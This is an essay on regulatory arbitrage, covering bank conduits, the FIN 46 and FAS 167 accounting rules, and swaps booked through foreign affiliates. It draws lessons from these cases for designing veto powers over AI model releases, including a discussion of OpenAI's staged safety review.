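# Regulatory Arbitrage in Finance and Medicine: Precedents for Designing AI Release Vetoes

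## What a veto covers and why firms route around it

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form or location of an activity so that a rule no longer applies, while the substance stays much the same. Banks have used it for decades to avoid rules on debt and risk. Medicine has its own ways around drug approval, some of which lawmakers created on purpose. Both histories are relevant to stopping a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) model before it reaches users. The large AI developers test new models before release, and some have given executives or a committee the power to hold a model back. That power achieves little if the developer can get much the same use out of the model in a form the power doesn't cover.

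A veto is the power of a reviewing body, inside or outside a firm, to stop an activity from going ahead. Its scope is the set of entities, products and activities it applies to, and its trigger is the event or threshold that makes a review compulsory. A veto can fail without anyone overruling it if an activity falls outside the scope or never sets off the trigger, because the activity then never reaches the reviewers.

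Suppose a city requires a yearly kitchen inspection of every restaurant company with more than 20 seats, and the inspector can close a kitchen that fails. The power to close kitchens is the veto, restaurant companies are its scope, and having more than 20 seats is the trigger.

### Breaking a rule, avoiding it, using an exemption

An owner with 30 seats who reports 20 has broken the rule. An owner with 12 seats who is never inspected is using the exemption as intended, because the city decided that small places were not worth an inspector's time. An owner engages in regulatory arbitrage when she splits 30 seats between two companies of 15 that share a kitchen, staff and till. Her forms are accurate, but the same 30 people still eat from a kitchen that nobody inspects.

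The legal scholar Victor Fleischer gave a widely used account of the practice in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). The parties exploit a gap between what a deal does economically and how the rules treat it, restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering" its economics. That last condition excludes an owner who takes out ten of her 30 seats. She also escapes the inspector, but she now feeds fewer people, and the city may be quite content with that. The owner of the two companies escapes inspection without changing anything about her business except some paperwork.

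Scholars often call arbitrage "perfectly legal", but that description is disputed. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) defines arbitrage much as Fleischer does, but Partnoy's abstract ends with a call to drop the phrase. He wants scholars to consider, among other things, what the decision-makers intended and whether they reasonably believed that their transaction should get the favourable treatment. On this view, an owner whose brother really does run the second company is in a different position from one who set it up on her lawyer's advice, even if their papers are identical. An inspector visiting the kitchen would struggle to apply this test, though a court with access to the owner's emails could.

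Not every mismatch between rules is an abuse. *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) discusses an instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under financial regulators' capital requirements, and concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself. That seems right, because tax officials and bank supervisors want to know different things about the same instrument. A mismatch becomes a problem when the activity a rule was written to cover continues outside the rule.

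### When the detour pays

A firm has a financial reason to take the detour when:

value of avoiding review > cost of restructuring + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose that inspection costs the 30-seat restaurant $10,000 a year in fees, repairs and lost evenings, and that running two companies instead of one costs an extra $6,000 a year. The owner thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the city will treat the two companies as one and fine her $20,000, so her expected penalty is $2,000. She splits the business because the expected cost of doing so is $8,000, which is less than the $10,000 cost of inspection.

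The city could triple the fine, which would raise the expected penalty to $6,000 and make the split not worthwhile. It could get the same result without fining anybody by speeding up inspections so that they cost her $7,000. But if the ordinance plainly counts seats company by company, no court will fine her, so the expected penalty is zero whatever the size of the fine. In that case, the city has to change the scope of the rule, make the split more expensive, or make the inspection cheaper.

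A firm that avoids a veto review escapes a possible refusal as well as delay. The firms with the most to gain from avoiding review therefore tend to be those that expect to fail, which are also the ones reviewers most need to see. The condition does not account for firms' concern for their reputations, for staff who may refuse to go along, or for customers' trust in approval, which sometimes makes it worth having. It also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, when the manager who gains from an early launch may have moved on before anyone pays a fine.

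The incentive to split also depends on whether the burden starts all at once or rises gradually. Under the city's rule, a company with 20 seats pays nothing and one with 21 pays $10,000, so splitting a 30-seat restaurant into two 15-seat companies saves the full $10,000. Suppose the city instead imposes a burden of $500 for every seat above ten. A 30-seat restaurant would still bear $10,000, but two 15-seat companies would bear $2,500 each. Splitting would then save $5,000 and cost $6,000, so the owner would keep her business whole even if she faced no fine for dividing it. Splitting it into three ten-seat companies would save the full $10,000, but the two extra companies would cost her $12,000.

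A sharp threshold lets a firm avoid the entire regulatory burden by making one small change of form. The veto itself can't be gradual, since a product is either released or not. But the review before the decision can be, ranging from a short check for modest products to months of testing for those that could do serious harm.

The 20-seat limit is also a bright-line test, a rule that depends on one fixed number or word. Such tests are easy to apply, they let firms know in advance where they stand, and an official can't easily bend them for a friend. But a firm's lawyers can also structure its arrangements to fit them exactly. Accountants let Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, keep certain entities' debts off its books if outsiders supplied three per cent of the capital. Some American rules on swaps came to depend on whether a parent company had given a "guarantee".

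Under a substance test, the inspector would instead ask who controls the kitchen and who bears its profits and losses, whatever the company register shows. The two restaurant companies would count as one. To have them counted separately, the owner would have to hand over real control or real money, and a merely cosmetic split would risk punishment. Substance tests lead to disputes, because people can honestly disagree about who controls a business and the owner knows far more about it than the inspector does.

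### Rule, avoidance, new rule

All of these quantities change over time. The economist Edward Kane described the relation between regulators and banks as a "regulatory dialectic". In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) treats regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis. His example is the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. He argues that avoidance began immediately after the first accord, while re-regulation came after a long delay and often under the pressure of a crisis. A lot of damage can happen during such a delay.

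Kane also gives a reason to expect restructuring to become cheaper. He argues that before the 2008 crisis, banks in rich countries could avoid rules cheaply because creditors allowed them great leeway in their accounts and because they could trade many opaque instruments at low cost. Avoidance then became cheaper elsewhere, he says, as derivative markets spread and banks saw the loopholes more clearly. He offers this as a possible explanation for why the crisis hit financial centres hardest, though there are others. The mechanism is still plausible, because once one restaurant owner has paid a lawyer to devise the two-company structure, later owners can buy it as a template.

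Naib (2002), in *Enron and the Regulatory Cycle*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, describes an older American case that went through the full cycle, drawing on a banking textbook by R. Glenn Hubbard. The bank failures of the early 1930s were followed by concern that competition had pushed banks into risky business. The Banking Act of 1933 introduced Regulation Q, which capped the interest banks could pay on savings and restricted interest on current accounts. In the 1960s, market interest rates rose above the cap, and savers began to look for higher returns elsewhere.

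Some of the money moved outside the rule's scope. Money market mutual funds, which arrived in 1971, offered savers something close to a bank deposit but were not subject to the cap because they were not banks. Institutions within the rule's scope changed the form of their products. Mutual savings banks created the NOW account, which paid interest and let customers make payments much as they would by cheque, and Citibank created a certificate of deposit that its holder could sell. Congress eventually gave way and phased out the ceilings through acts passed in 1980 and 1982, so the new rule at the end of Kane's cycle can be looser than the old one. Naib also blames Regulation Q for many of the troubles of banks and savings institutions in the 1980s, but a short retelling cannot establish that.

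Firms can avoid a rule by changing their location as well as their legal form. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that competition over AI will force governments and companies to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where each country has its own rules. Countries with similar interests might form clubs with common rules, though he expects national rivalry to hinder this.

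### OpenAI's review in November 2026

For now, AI developers themselves run much of the review their models get. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the developers' published policies and lists features they share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. The policies differ a good deal in detail, so it helps to look at one closely.

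OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the life of a model into three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work, as when OpenAI's employees give it practical tasks. In external deployment, the model becomes available more broadly to people and organisations.

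A model gains much more access when it moves from research to internal deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model in internal deployment can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour before the model leaves the sandbox. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs a wider set of evaluations, and outside parties also test its most capable models.

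OpenAI states one firm condition for advancing a model to the next stage, a safety review, so one review falls between research and internal deployment and another between internal and external deployment. In the sentence that requires the review, OpenAI doesn't name the reviewer or set a pass mark. OpenAI also writes that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but it describes this as a practice and doesn't name anyone who could block the model.

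The wording about the two oversight bodies is weaker. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with" its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, and "overseen by" the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In ordinary English, the "may" covers both bodies, but 日本時事新聞 applied it only to the advisory group and reported the committee's oversight as fact. On either reading, a model could pass from one stage to the next without the advisory group reviewing it and without OpenAI departing from this text.

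OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an older document, is more definite about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee provides oversight. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical while still under development, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for deployment.

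Strictly speaking, the advisory group has no veto over deployment. The leadership does, and it also has a business to run. The board committee is a better candidate for an independent veto. When OpenAI made the committee independent, the Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that it would be able to delay releases until a model met safety criteria. Tweakers did not report any such power over the earlier stages.

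The system has held a model back at least once. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems told the press "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). OpenAI may also be moving the trigger earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify this requirement.

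### Who can change the rule

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can rewrite it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was planning an update to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. That update may well make the framework stricter, and METR counts periodic updates among the normal features of such policies. But a firm that can amend its own veto can move the threshold, which the restaurant owner cannot do, and the main consequence is whatever embarrassment follows.

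A company can't change a veto created by statute on its own. An American drug company, for example, would have to persuade Congress to amend the law that requires the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new medicine before sale, and it faces courts and penalties if it ignores that law. But a legislature may take years to close a gap in a statute, which is the delay in Kane's cycle, while a company can close a gap in its own policy within days of finding it.

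OpenAI's board committee falls somewhere between the two. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the stock in the for-profit OpenAI Group. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI split into these two entities after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 describes the structure, which OpenAI would presumably find harder to change alone than a policy document.

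OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing it, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. An official trying to enforce one of those extra practices would need another legal basis, such as a commitment to an attorney general or a misleading statement to customers.

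## Bank conduits that moved assets but kept the risk

Bank regulators limit a bank's overall lending rather than approving each loan. They do this by making the bank hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to its assets. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks used conduits to keep hundreds of billions of dollars of assets largely outside that limit. A conduit is a special-purpose entity, a company or trust that a bank sponsors solely to buy long-term assets with money borrowed for days or weeks. The bank no longer counted the assets as its own, but it had promised to pay if the conduit couldn't.

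### How a conduit worked

Suppose a manufacturer's customers owe it $50 million. The manufacturer sells these claims to a conduit for a little less, and the discount covers the first losses if some customers fail to pay. The conduit raises the cash by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by its assets. According to *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), a guidance paper for accountants, a bank refers a company like this manufacturer to a conduit instead of making the loan itself because it avoids higher capital charges and still earns fees.

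Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013) that conduits' assets typically matured in three to five years, while most of their commercial paper matured in 30 days or less. A conduit holding a four-year loan might therefore have to borrow again nearly fifty times before the loan came due. Conduits borrowed mainly from money market funds, which want safe investments that they can leave quickly. A fund that became worried could decline to buy new commercial paper when its old paper matured.

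The funds tolerated this because the sponsoring bank promised to pay them if the conduit could not find new lenders. Some of these promises were large relative to the bank's capital. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's main regulatory capital of $91 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion of conduit paper and $31 billion of capital.

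### A guarantee that excluded default

American regulators distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed this covered temporary funding problems, such as a week with few buyers for new commercial paper, and until 2004 they required no capital for the usual short-term version.

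According to Acharya and colleagues, most sponsors' contracts defined default as a fall below investment grade for rated assets, or as a rise in late payments beyond a set threshold for unrated ones. Both measures change slowly, whereas half of all new commercial paper matured overnight, and the median maturity of paper outstanding was 28 days.

A hypothetical conduit holds $100 million of mortgages, and its contract treats them as in default once 10 per cent of the borrowers have fallen behind. In March the share of borrowers behind rises from 3 per cent to 6 per cent, and the money market funds stop renewing their paper. Because the mortgages are not yet in default, the bank has to repay the funds in full and take the mortgages as the paper matures over the next few weeks. In June the share passes 10 per cent and the exclusion for default applies, but the bank had finished repaying the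 funds in April, so it bears the losses.

A sudden collapse could in theory have caused investors losses before their paper matured, but this did not happen to any investor with a liquidity guarantee, even during the crisis. Chen (2022), in *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, also concluded from a mathematical model that if the paper's maturity is short enough, credit losses stay with the bank just as they would under a credit guarantee.

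The difference in capital was large. The standard requirement was 8 per cent of assets, adjusted for risk. The table is based on $100 million of assets that count at full value, such as ordinary corporate loans.

| The bank's position | Amount that counts | Capital at 8 per cent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owns the assets, or gives a credit guarantee | $100 million | $8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
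| Liquidity guarantee of a year or less, under the 2004 rule | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $50 million | $4 million |

Sponsors usually also gave a conduit some credit protection, which reduced the saving. If a bank covered the first $10 million of losses and gave a short-term liquidity guarantee on the other $90 million, the 2004 rule counted the $10 million in full and a tenth of the $90 million. The bank then needed $1.52 million of capital, still less than a fifth of $8 million.

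Acharya and colleagues also roughly estimated what the relief was worth, assuming that capital cost a bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing. Avoiding $8 million of capital on $100 million of assets therefore saved $400,000 a year. Two banks' published figures suggested that conduits earned only about 0.1 per cent of their assets, or $100,000 on $100 million. With full capital behind it, such a conduit would have lost $300,000 a year. The estimate relies on figures from two banks and leaves out running costs, but bankers said much the same at the time. One told the trade newsletter Asset Securitization Report that the deals didn't yield enough to make sense with 8 per cent capital.

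### FIN 46 and the expected loss note

The first serious attempt to bring conduits back onto banks' books came in January 2003, after Enron's collapse had drawn attention to off-balance-sheet entities. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, issued an interpretation known as FIN 46. It required the party that stood to bear most of an entity's expected losses to consolidate that entity, which means including its assets and debts in the party's own accounts. If no party stood to bear most of the losses, the party that stood to receive most of the expected gains had to consolidate it.

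FIN 46 was a substance test because it depended on who bore the risk, regardless of who owned the shares. But it measured risk with a single calculation and set the threshold at half, so banks could look for someone else to take just over half of the expected losses.

According to the trade magazine CFO, Bank of America got some customers to put their own portions of a conduit back on their books, but few other companies were willing. A few banks considered merging their conduits so that no sponsor would have a majority of the risk, but this would have exposed each bank to its competitors' clients. Most settled on selling an "expected loss note", a small investment that absorbed the conduit's first losses in return for a high rate of interest. The buyer then bore most of the expected losses and had to consolidate the conduit. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation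 Puzzle* described hedge funds as the intended buyers in a related market, where banks packaged debt into securities.

First the bank had to estimate the expected loss. At Mellon Financial, whose conduit held $1.2 billion, the manager had seen no losses in 12 years, but he doubted that the accountants would accept an estimate of zero. His team treated every downgraded asset as if it had defaulted and simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. The auditors accepted an estimate below 0.1 per cent of the assets.

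CFO illustrated the cost with a higher figure. If expected losses are 0.2 per cent of a $100 million pool, the note is worth $200,000, and an investor who wants a 25 per cent return must receive $50,000 a year. Lawyers and accountants cost extra. Even so, $50,000 was much less than the $400,000 a year that Acharya and colleagues estimated a bank saved on capital.

A $200,000 note can satisfy a test based on who bears most of the expected losses, because an average gives little weight to rare disasters. Suppose a bank's model has 2,000 equally likely outcomes for next year. The pool loses $200,000 in 200 of them, $20 million in one, and nothing in the rest. The losses across all outcomes total $60 million. The investor, who takes the first $200,000 of any loss, bears $40.2 million of that total, or 67 per cent, and so has to consolidate the conduit. If the $20 million loss happens, the investor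 loses $200,000 and the bank loses $19.8 million.

Sponsors also had a reason to spare the investor even the small losses. In early 2004 Citibank found that one of its conduits, Eureka, held about $200 million of claims connected with Parmalat, an Italian food company involved in a huge fraud. The bank bought the claims out of the conduit. This was ordinary practice and protected the holders of commercial paper, but Asset Securitization Report could not find out whether the noteholder, who was earning as much as 20 per cent for taking first losses, would lose anything. Ronald Lott, who had written FIN 46, was watching the case and thought that a bank that took losses ahead of the noteholder might not deserve to keep the conduit off its books.

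The accounting rule did have an effect. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of conduit paper began to decline when FASB first proposed FIN 46. Most of the decline came from North American banks, the ones subject to the new American standard and its Canadian counterpart, so a general slump in demand is a less likely cause. They also documented the costly restructuring those banks used to avoid consolidation. FASB seems not to have foreseen the restructuring, since a conference speaker quoted in Asset Securitization Report's *Is there ABCP post FIN 46* said some of its members were surprised that anyone would try it.

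The notes worked well. According to Acharya and colleagues, Citibank restructured two large conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. An industry group later estimated that expected loss notes made up only about 0.1 per cent of all conduit assets.

### The regulators' exclusion

Capital rules normally start from a bank's published accounts, so a bank that had to consolidate a conduit would face a higher capital requirement unless regulators intervened. In October 2003 they temporarily let banks exclude consolidated conduit assets from risk-weighted assets when calculating that requirement. On 20 July 2004 the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004) announced that four federal agencies were making the exclusion permanent.

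The agencies gave their reasons in the rule itself, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004). They thought full consolidation would overstate sponsors' risk, because sponsors faced "limited risk exposure", mostly confined to the guarantees they had given. The companies that sold assets to conduits also absorbed some of the losses. Conduits had lost very little up to 2004, so this was a reasonable view. But the guarantees could make a sponsor pay for the whole portfolio, and many conduits held similar assets and borrowed from the same kind of lender.

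The agencies recognized that a liquidity guarantee might require a bank to buy assets "at the first sign of deterioration", which would then expose it to credit risk. They had therefore proposed counting short-term liquidity guarantees at 20 per cent of their value. Seven of the 13 respondents said that was too high, and six of those suggested 5 to 10 per cent. One respondent warned that American banks would lose business to foreign competitors. The agencies settled on 10 per cent, saying that recent bank examinations also supported the lower figure.

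The agencies also tried to separate liquidity support from credit support. A guarantee would count in full if the bank could use it to buy assets that were overdue by more than a set limit, which the agencies raised from 60 days to 90 after the industry objected. The limit did little to separate the two. A fund holding 28-day paper could leave long before an asset was 90 days overdue, and the bank could buy the asset on day 80 and still have the guarantee treated as liquidity support.

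American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without adjusting for risk. The agencies had excluded conduits from the risk-based capital requirement, but refused a commenter's request to exclude them from the leverage ratio too. However, the leverage ratio covered only assets on a bank's balance sheet. A bank that had sold an expected loss note did not consolidate its conduit, so the conduit's assets stayed out of both calculations.

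### What the crisis showed

The market for conduit paper was flat from late 2001 to late 2004, while accountants and regulators argued over it. It doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion. The timing fits the capital explanation but doesn't prove it, because low returns on long-term bonds also led investors to look for safe assets that paid slightly more.

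Acharya and colleagues therefore looked at which banks sponsored conduits. They matched reports by the rating agency Moody's on virtually all conduits between 2001 and 2009 with the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation above the average had about 40 per cent less exposure than the mean. The relationship disappeared when they ran the same test on credit guarantees, which protected investors almost identically but brought no capital relief. If thinly capitalised banks had sponsored conduits because they liked them as investments, the relationship should have appeared for credit guarantees too.

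Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways. Elsewhere in Europe, banks had to put conduits on their balance sheets when they adopted international accounting standards, but most regulators still treated the conduits as off the balance sheet for capital purposes. Sponsors there kept their conduits, so the accounting change alone evidently did little to deter them.

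The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds with American mortgage investments. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the rate at which banks lend to one another jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December the volume of paper had fallen to $833 billion. As investors left, conduits turned to their sponsors. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Asset-backed Commercial Paper Market* (2008) reports that many called on the banks' back-up lines.

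Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5 per cent of the commercial paper that investors held in July 2007 had entered default by the end of 2008. They counted a conduit as in default whenever they could not confirm that it had repaid its investors. All of the defaults came from two weaker arrangements, extendible notes and structured investment vehicles (SIVs). Extendible notes let a conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, so its assets could default before repayment was due. SIVs were conduits that also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee.

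| Type of guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Credit and liquidity guarantees gave investors the same result, though the capital charge for credit guarantees was at least ten times that for liquidity guarantees.

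The sponsors' losses are much harder to measure, because banks did not publish them for each conduit. Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5 and 15 per cent of their value, which gives losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for sponsors and $2 billion to $5 billion for outside investors. They attribute the larger range to commercial banks, but their breakdown shows that it covers all sponsors, with commercial banks losing about $52 billion to $154 billion. These amounts depend on the assumed loss rates, but sponsors bear nearly all of the losses at either rate.

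The guarantees were ruinous for some banks. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank, would have needed 80 per cent more capital if its conduit assets had been on its balance sheet. It could not honour its guarantees, and on 17 August 2007 it became the first bank to receive a bailout. Across the 30 largest sponsors, the extra capital needed would have averaged only 6 per cent of existing capital, or $69 billion in all. The researchers argue that an 8 per cent charge would probably have stopped banks from setting up conduits, because the conduits would no longer have been profitable. They don't claim that the charge would have covered every loss.

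Chen found that American banks giving liquidity guarantees faced some discipline. Their share prices fell when more of the conduits' paper matured overnight, which is when the banks were most exposed. They also held higher regulatory capital ratios than comparable banks that gave no such guarantees. Acharya and colleagues, whose sample included European banks, found that heavier users of conduits had less equity relative to total assets. Both results can be true because regulatory ratios adjust assets for risk and the plain equity ratio does not. Although investors noticed the guarantees, the market for the conduits' paper still doubled.

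### The repair of 2010

In June 2009 FASB issued FAS 166 and FAS 167, which took effect at the start of 2010. FAS 166 abolished a category of passive entities that banks had been able to keep off their books automatically. FAS 167 dropped the calculation of who bore more than half of the expected losses. Under the new rule, a firm had to consolidate an entity if it had the power to direct the activities that mattered most to the entity's performance and had to absorb losses that could be significant. Selling a small note no longer kept a conduit off a bank's books, because the bank still ran the conduit and still faced the large losses.

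This time, bank regulators moved in the same direction. In December 2009 they ended the exclusion for conduits and included the newly consolidated assets in both the risk-based and leverage calculations, giving banks up to a year to adjust their risk-based ratios.

Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018), in *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval and Sale*, estimated that the new standards brought $811 billion of assets onto bank balance sheets, or 5.6 per cent of all bank assets. Only about a tenth of that came from conduits, which had shrunk since 2007. Most of the total was credit card debt in trusts that the automatic exemption had previously covered. Dou's narrower count, in *The Spillover Effect of Consolidating Securitization Entities on Small Business Lending*, was $378 billion for commercial banks at the end of March 2010.

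The reform also changed how banks lent. Dou and colleagues examined 4.7 million mortgage applications to 973 banks between 2005 and 2014, comparing 33 banks that had to consolidate entities against banks that did not. When a bank took on assets equal to 10 per cent of its total assets, it approved 3.8 per cent fewer mortgages and raised the rate at which it sold new mortgages by 11 per cent. To check whether the financial crisis could explain this, they repeated the test as if the rule had taken effect in 2008, and found no effect in that year or the next.

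Such a bank reduced the mortgages on its balance sheet by the equivalent of 3.15 per cent of its total assets, with 2.6 points coming from selling more mortgages and 0.55 points from approving fewer. Many of the buyers were institutions with lighter capital requirements than banks or none at all, which looks like the next round of Kane's cycle of rule and avoidance. But most of the risk in a sold mortgage leaves the bank, whereas the risk of a conduit with a liquidity guarantee did not. The sales therefore satisfied the purpose of the consolidation rule, although the researchers warn that they may have made the financial system as a whole less stable.

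Some of the harm fell on borrowers whose loans had never been in a special-purpose entity. Dou compared consolidating banks with banks that securitised similar amounts and lent in the same counties, and found that the consolidating banks cut small-business lending by 13 per cent. The number of small businesses grew more slowly in counties where these banks had a larger market share. Dou cautions that the figures do not prove causation, because banks were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

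Ahn, Bonsall and colleagues (2020), in *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?*, show that banks, particularly weakly capitalised ones, also stayed outside the new test by handing the servicing of securitised loans to third parties. A servicer collects payments and deals with borrowers who fall behind, so a bank that gave up the job also gave up much of the power that counts under FAS 167. The researchers consider this legitimate and in line with the intent of the rules.

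Their view can be challenged because the test requires both power and exposure to losses, so a bank could in principle give up the power and keep the losses. Ahn and colleagues checked for this by examining how shareholders priced the banks' risk. After the reform, shareholders treated securitised assets on the balance sheet as just as risky for the bank as its ordinary assets, and those off the balance sheet as no risk to it. If shareholders judged correctly, banks that stayed outside the rule had given up the risk as well as the control. But shareholders can be wrong, and the study could not show how banks would behave in another crisis.

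### Support that no contract requires

FIN 46 and FAS 167 both rely heavily on what a bank has agreed to do. But a sponsor may also pay when it has no obligation, because letting an entity fail would damage the sponsor's reputation or frighten its other lenders. SIVs were the prominent case in 2007, and several sponsors rescued them even though much of their longer-term debt had no guarantee. In December 2007 Citigroup said it would take about $49 billion of SIV assets onto its balance sheet, although no contract required it to.

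Accountants had recognized the difficulty two months earlier. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* told sponsors to consider whether any help beyond their contracts amounted to an implicit stake in the conduit. The relevant factors included an economic incentive to step in, a history of doing so in similar situations, and whether support would be illegal or create a conflict of interest. It also told sponsors to stop treating the summer's events as an anomaly when they modelled expected losses. Adding worse scenarios could push a noteholder's share of those losses below half, which would return the conduit to the bank's books. The run was already two months old when the paper was written.

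The Basel Committee, which wrote the Basel accords, addressed the wider problem in its 2017 guidelines on step-in risk, the risk that a bank will support an entity outside its consolidated accounts without a contract, or beyond what a contract requires. Banks are supposed to identify the entities they might rescue, estimate the effect on their capital and access to cash, and report the results to their supervisors. The guidelines set no automatic capital charge, so how well they work depends largely on whether banks admit in advance that they would rescue entities they have no duty to support.

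## Booking trades through foreign affiliates

Banks had kept conduits outside the capital rules by wording their guarantees carefully. A few years after the financial crisis, the largest American banks moved much of their swaps trading outside new American rules by removing guarantees. Staff in New York could still arrange a trade, but the bank recorded it in a London affiliate, a separate company in the same group. The affiliate was then the booking entity, meaning the legal party to the trade, and the contract no longer obliged the American parent to pay if the affiliate couldn't.

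### What a swap is and what Congress required

A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something uncertain, often an interest rate. Suppose an American bank and a German bank agree a ten-year interest rate swap on €100 million. Each year the German bank owes a fixed 2 per cent and the American bank owes the market rate. If the market rate is 3 per cent, the American bank pays the difference, €1 million. The €100 million, called the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dodd-Frank Trade Mandate* (2016) put the notional amount of all interest rate swaps at about $320 trillion in June 2015, which made the market for them by far the largest financial market.

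The money at risk is much less than the notional amount, but it can build up over years. If the American bank fails after one year and the market expects rates to stay at 3 per cent, the German bank loses a contract worth €1 million a year for nine more years. Another bank would charge most of that €9 million up front to offer the same terms. Credit default swaps, in which one party promises to pay if a borrower defaults, can produce larger and more sudden losses. The American insurer AIG nearly failed in September 2008 because a subsidiary had sold such swaps through its London office and AIG had guaranteed them.

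Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Swap dealers above a certain size had to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator of swaps. They had to send standard swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties, collects collateral from both and pays one if the other defaults. The most widely used swaps also had to trade on open electronic platforms. For swaps that bypassed a clearing house, the parties had to post collateral, or margin, with each other. These duties are not a veto, because the CFTC doesn't approve individual trades, but like a veto they apply only within a defined scope.

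Open trading threatened the dealers' income. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson, 2015), reported that swaps dealing brought 16 large global banks an estimated $40 billion to $60 billion a year. *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios) later found that the contracts that moved most fully onto central platforms became 12 to 19 per cent more liquid than a control group, mainly because dealers competed harder. That competition benefits customers and reduces what dealers earn on each trade.

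Under section 2(i) of the amended Commodity Exchange Act, the rules apply to activities outside the United States only if those activities have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce or effect on it, or if they break rules that the CFTC has made to prevent evasion. Levinson traces this wording to Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, who drafted it to head off an amendment that would have exempted all of banks' overseas operations. It seemed to reassure the banks, but late in 2010 one of Gensler's legal aides told the commissioners that it gave them authority over American banks' swaps worldwide.

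### The word "guarantee"

"Direct and significant" is a very broad substance test, of little use to a trader who has to decide within seconds which rules cover a trade. The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) turned it into a more usable test of whether an American company guaranteed the foreign party's obligations. If one did, the risk came back to the United States, so the rules generally applied.

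This looked comprehensive when the CFTC was drafting it because, according to Levinson, virtually all swaps booked by American banks' foreign affiliates carried a guarantee from the parent in New York.

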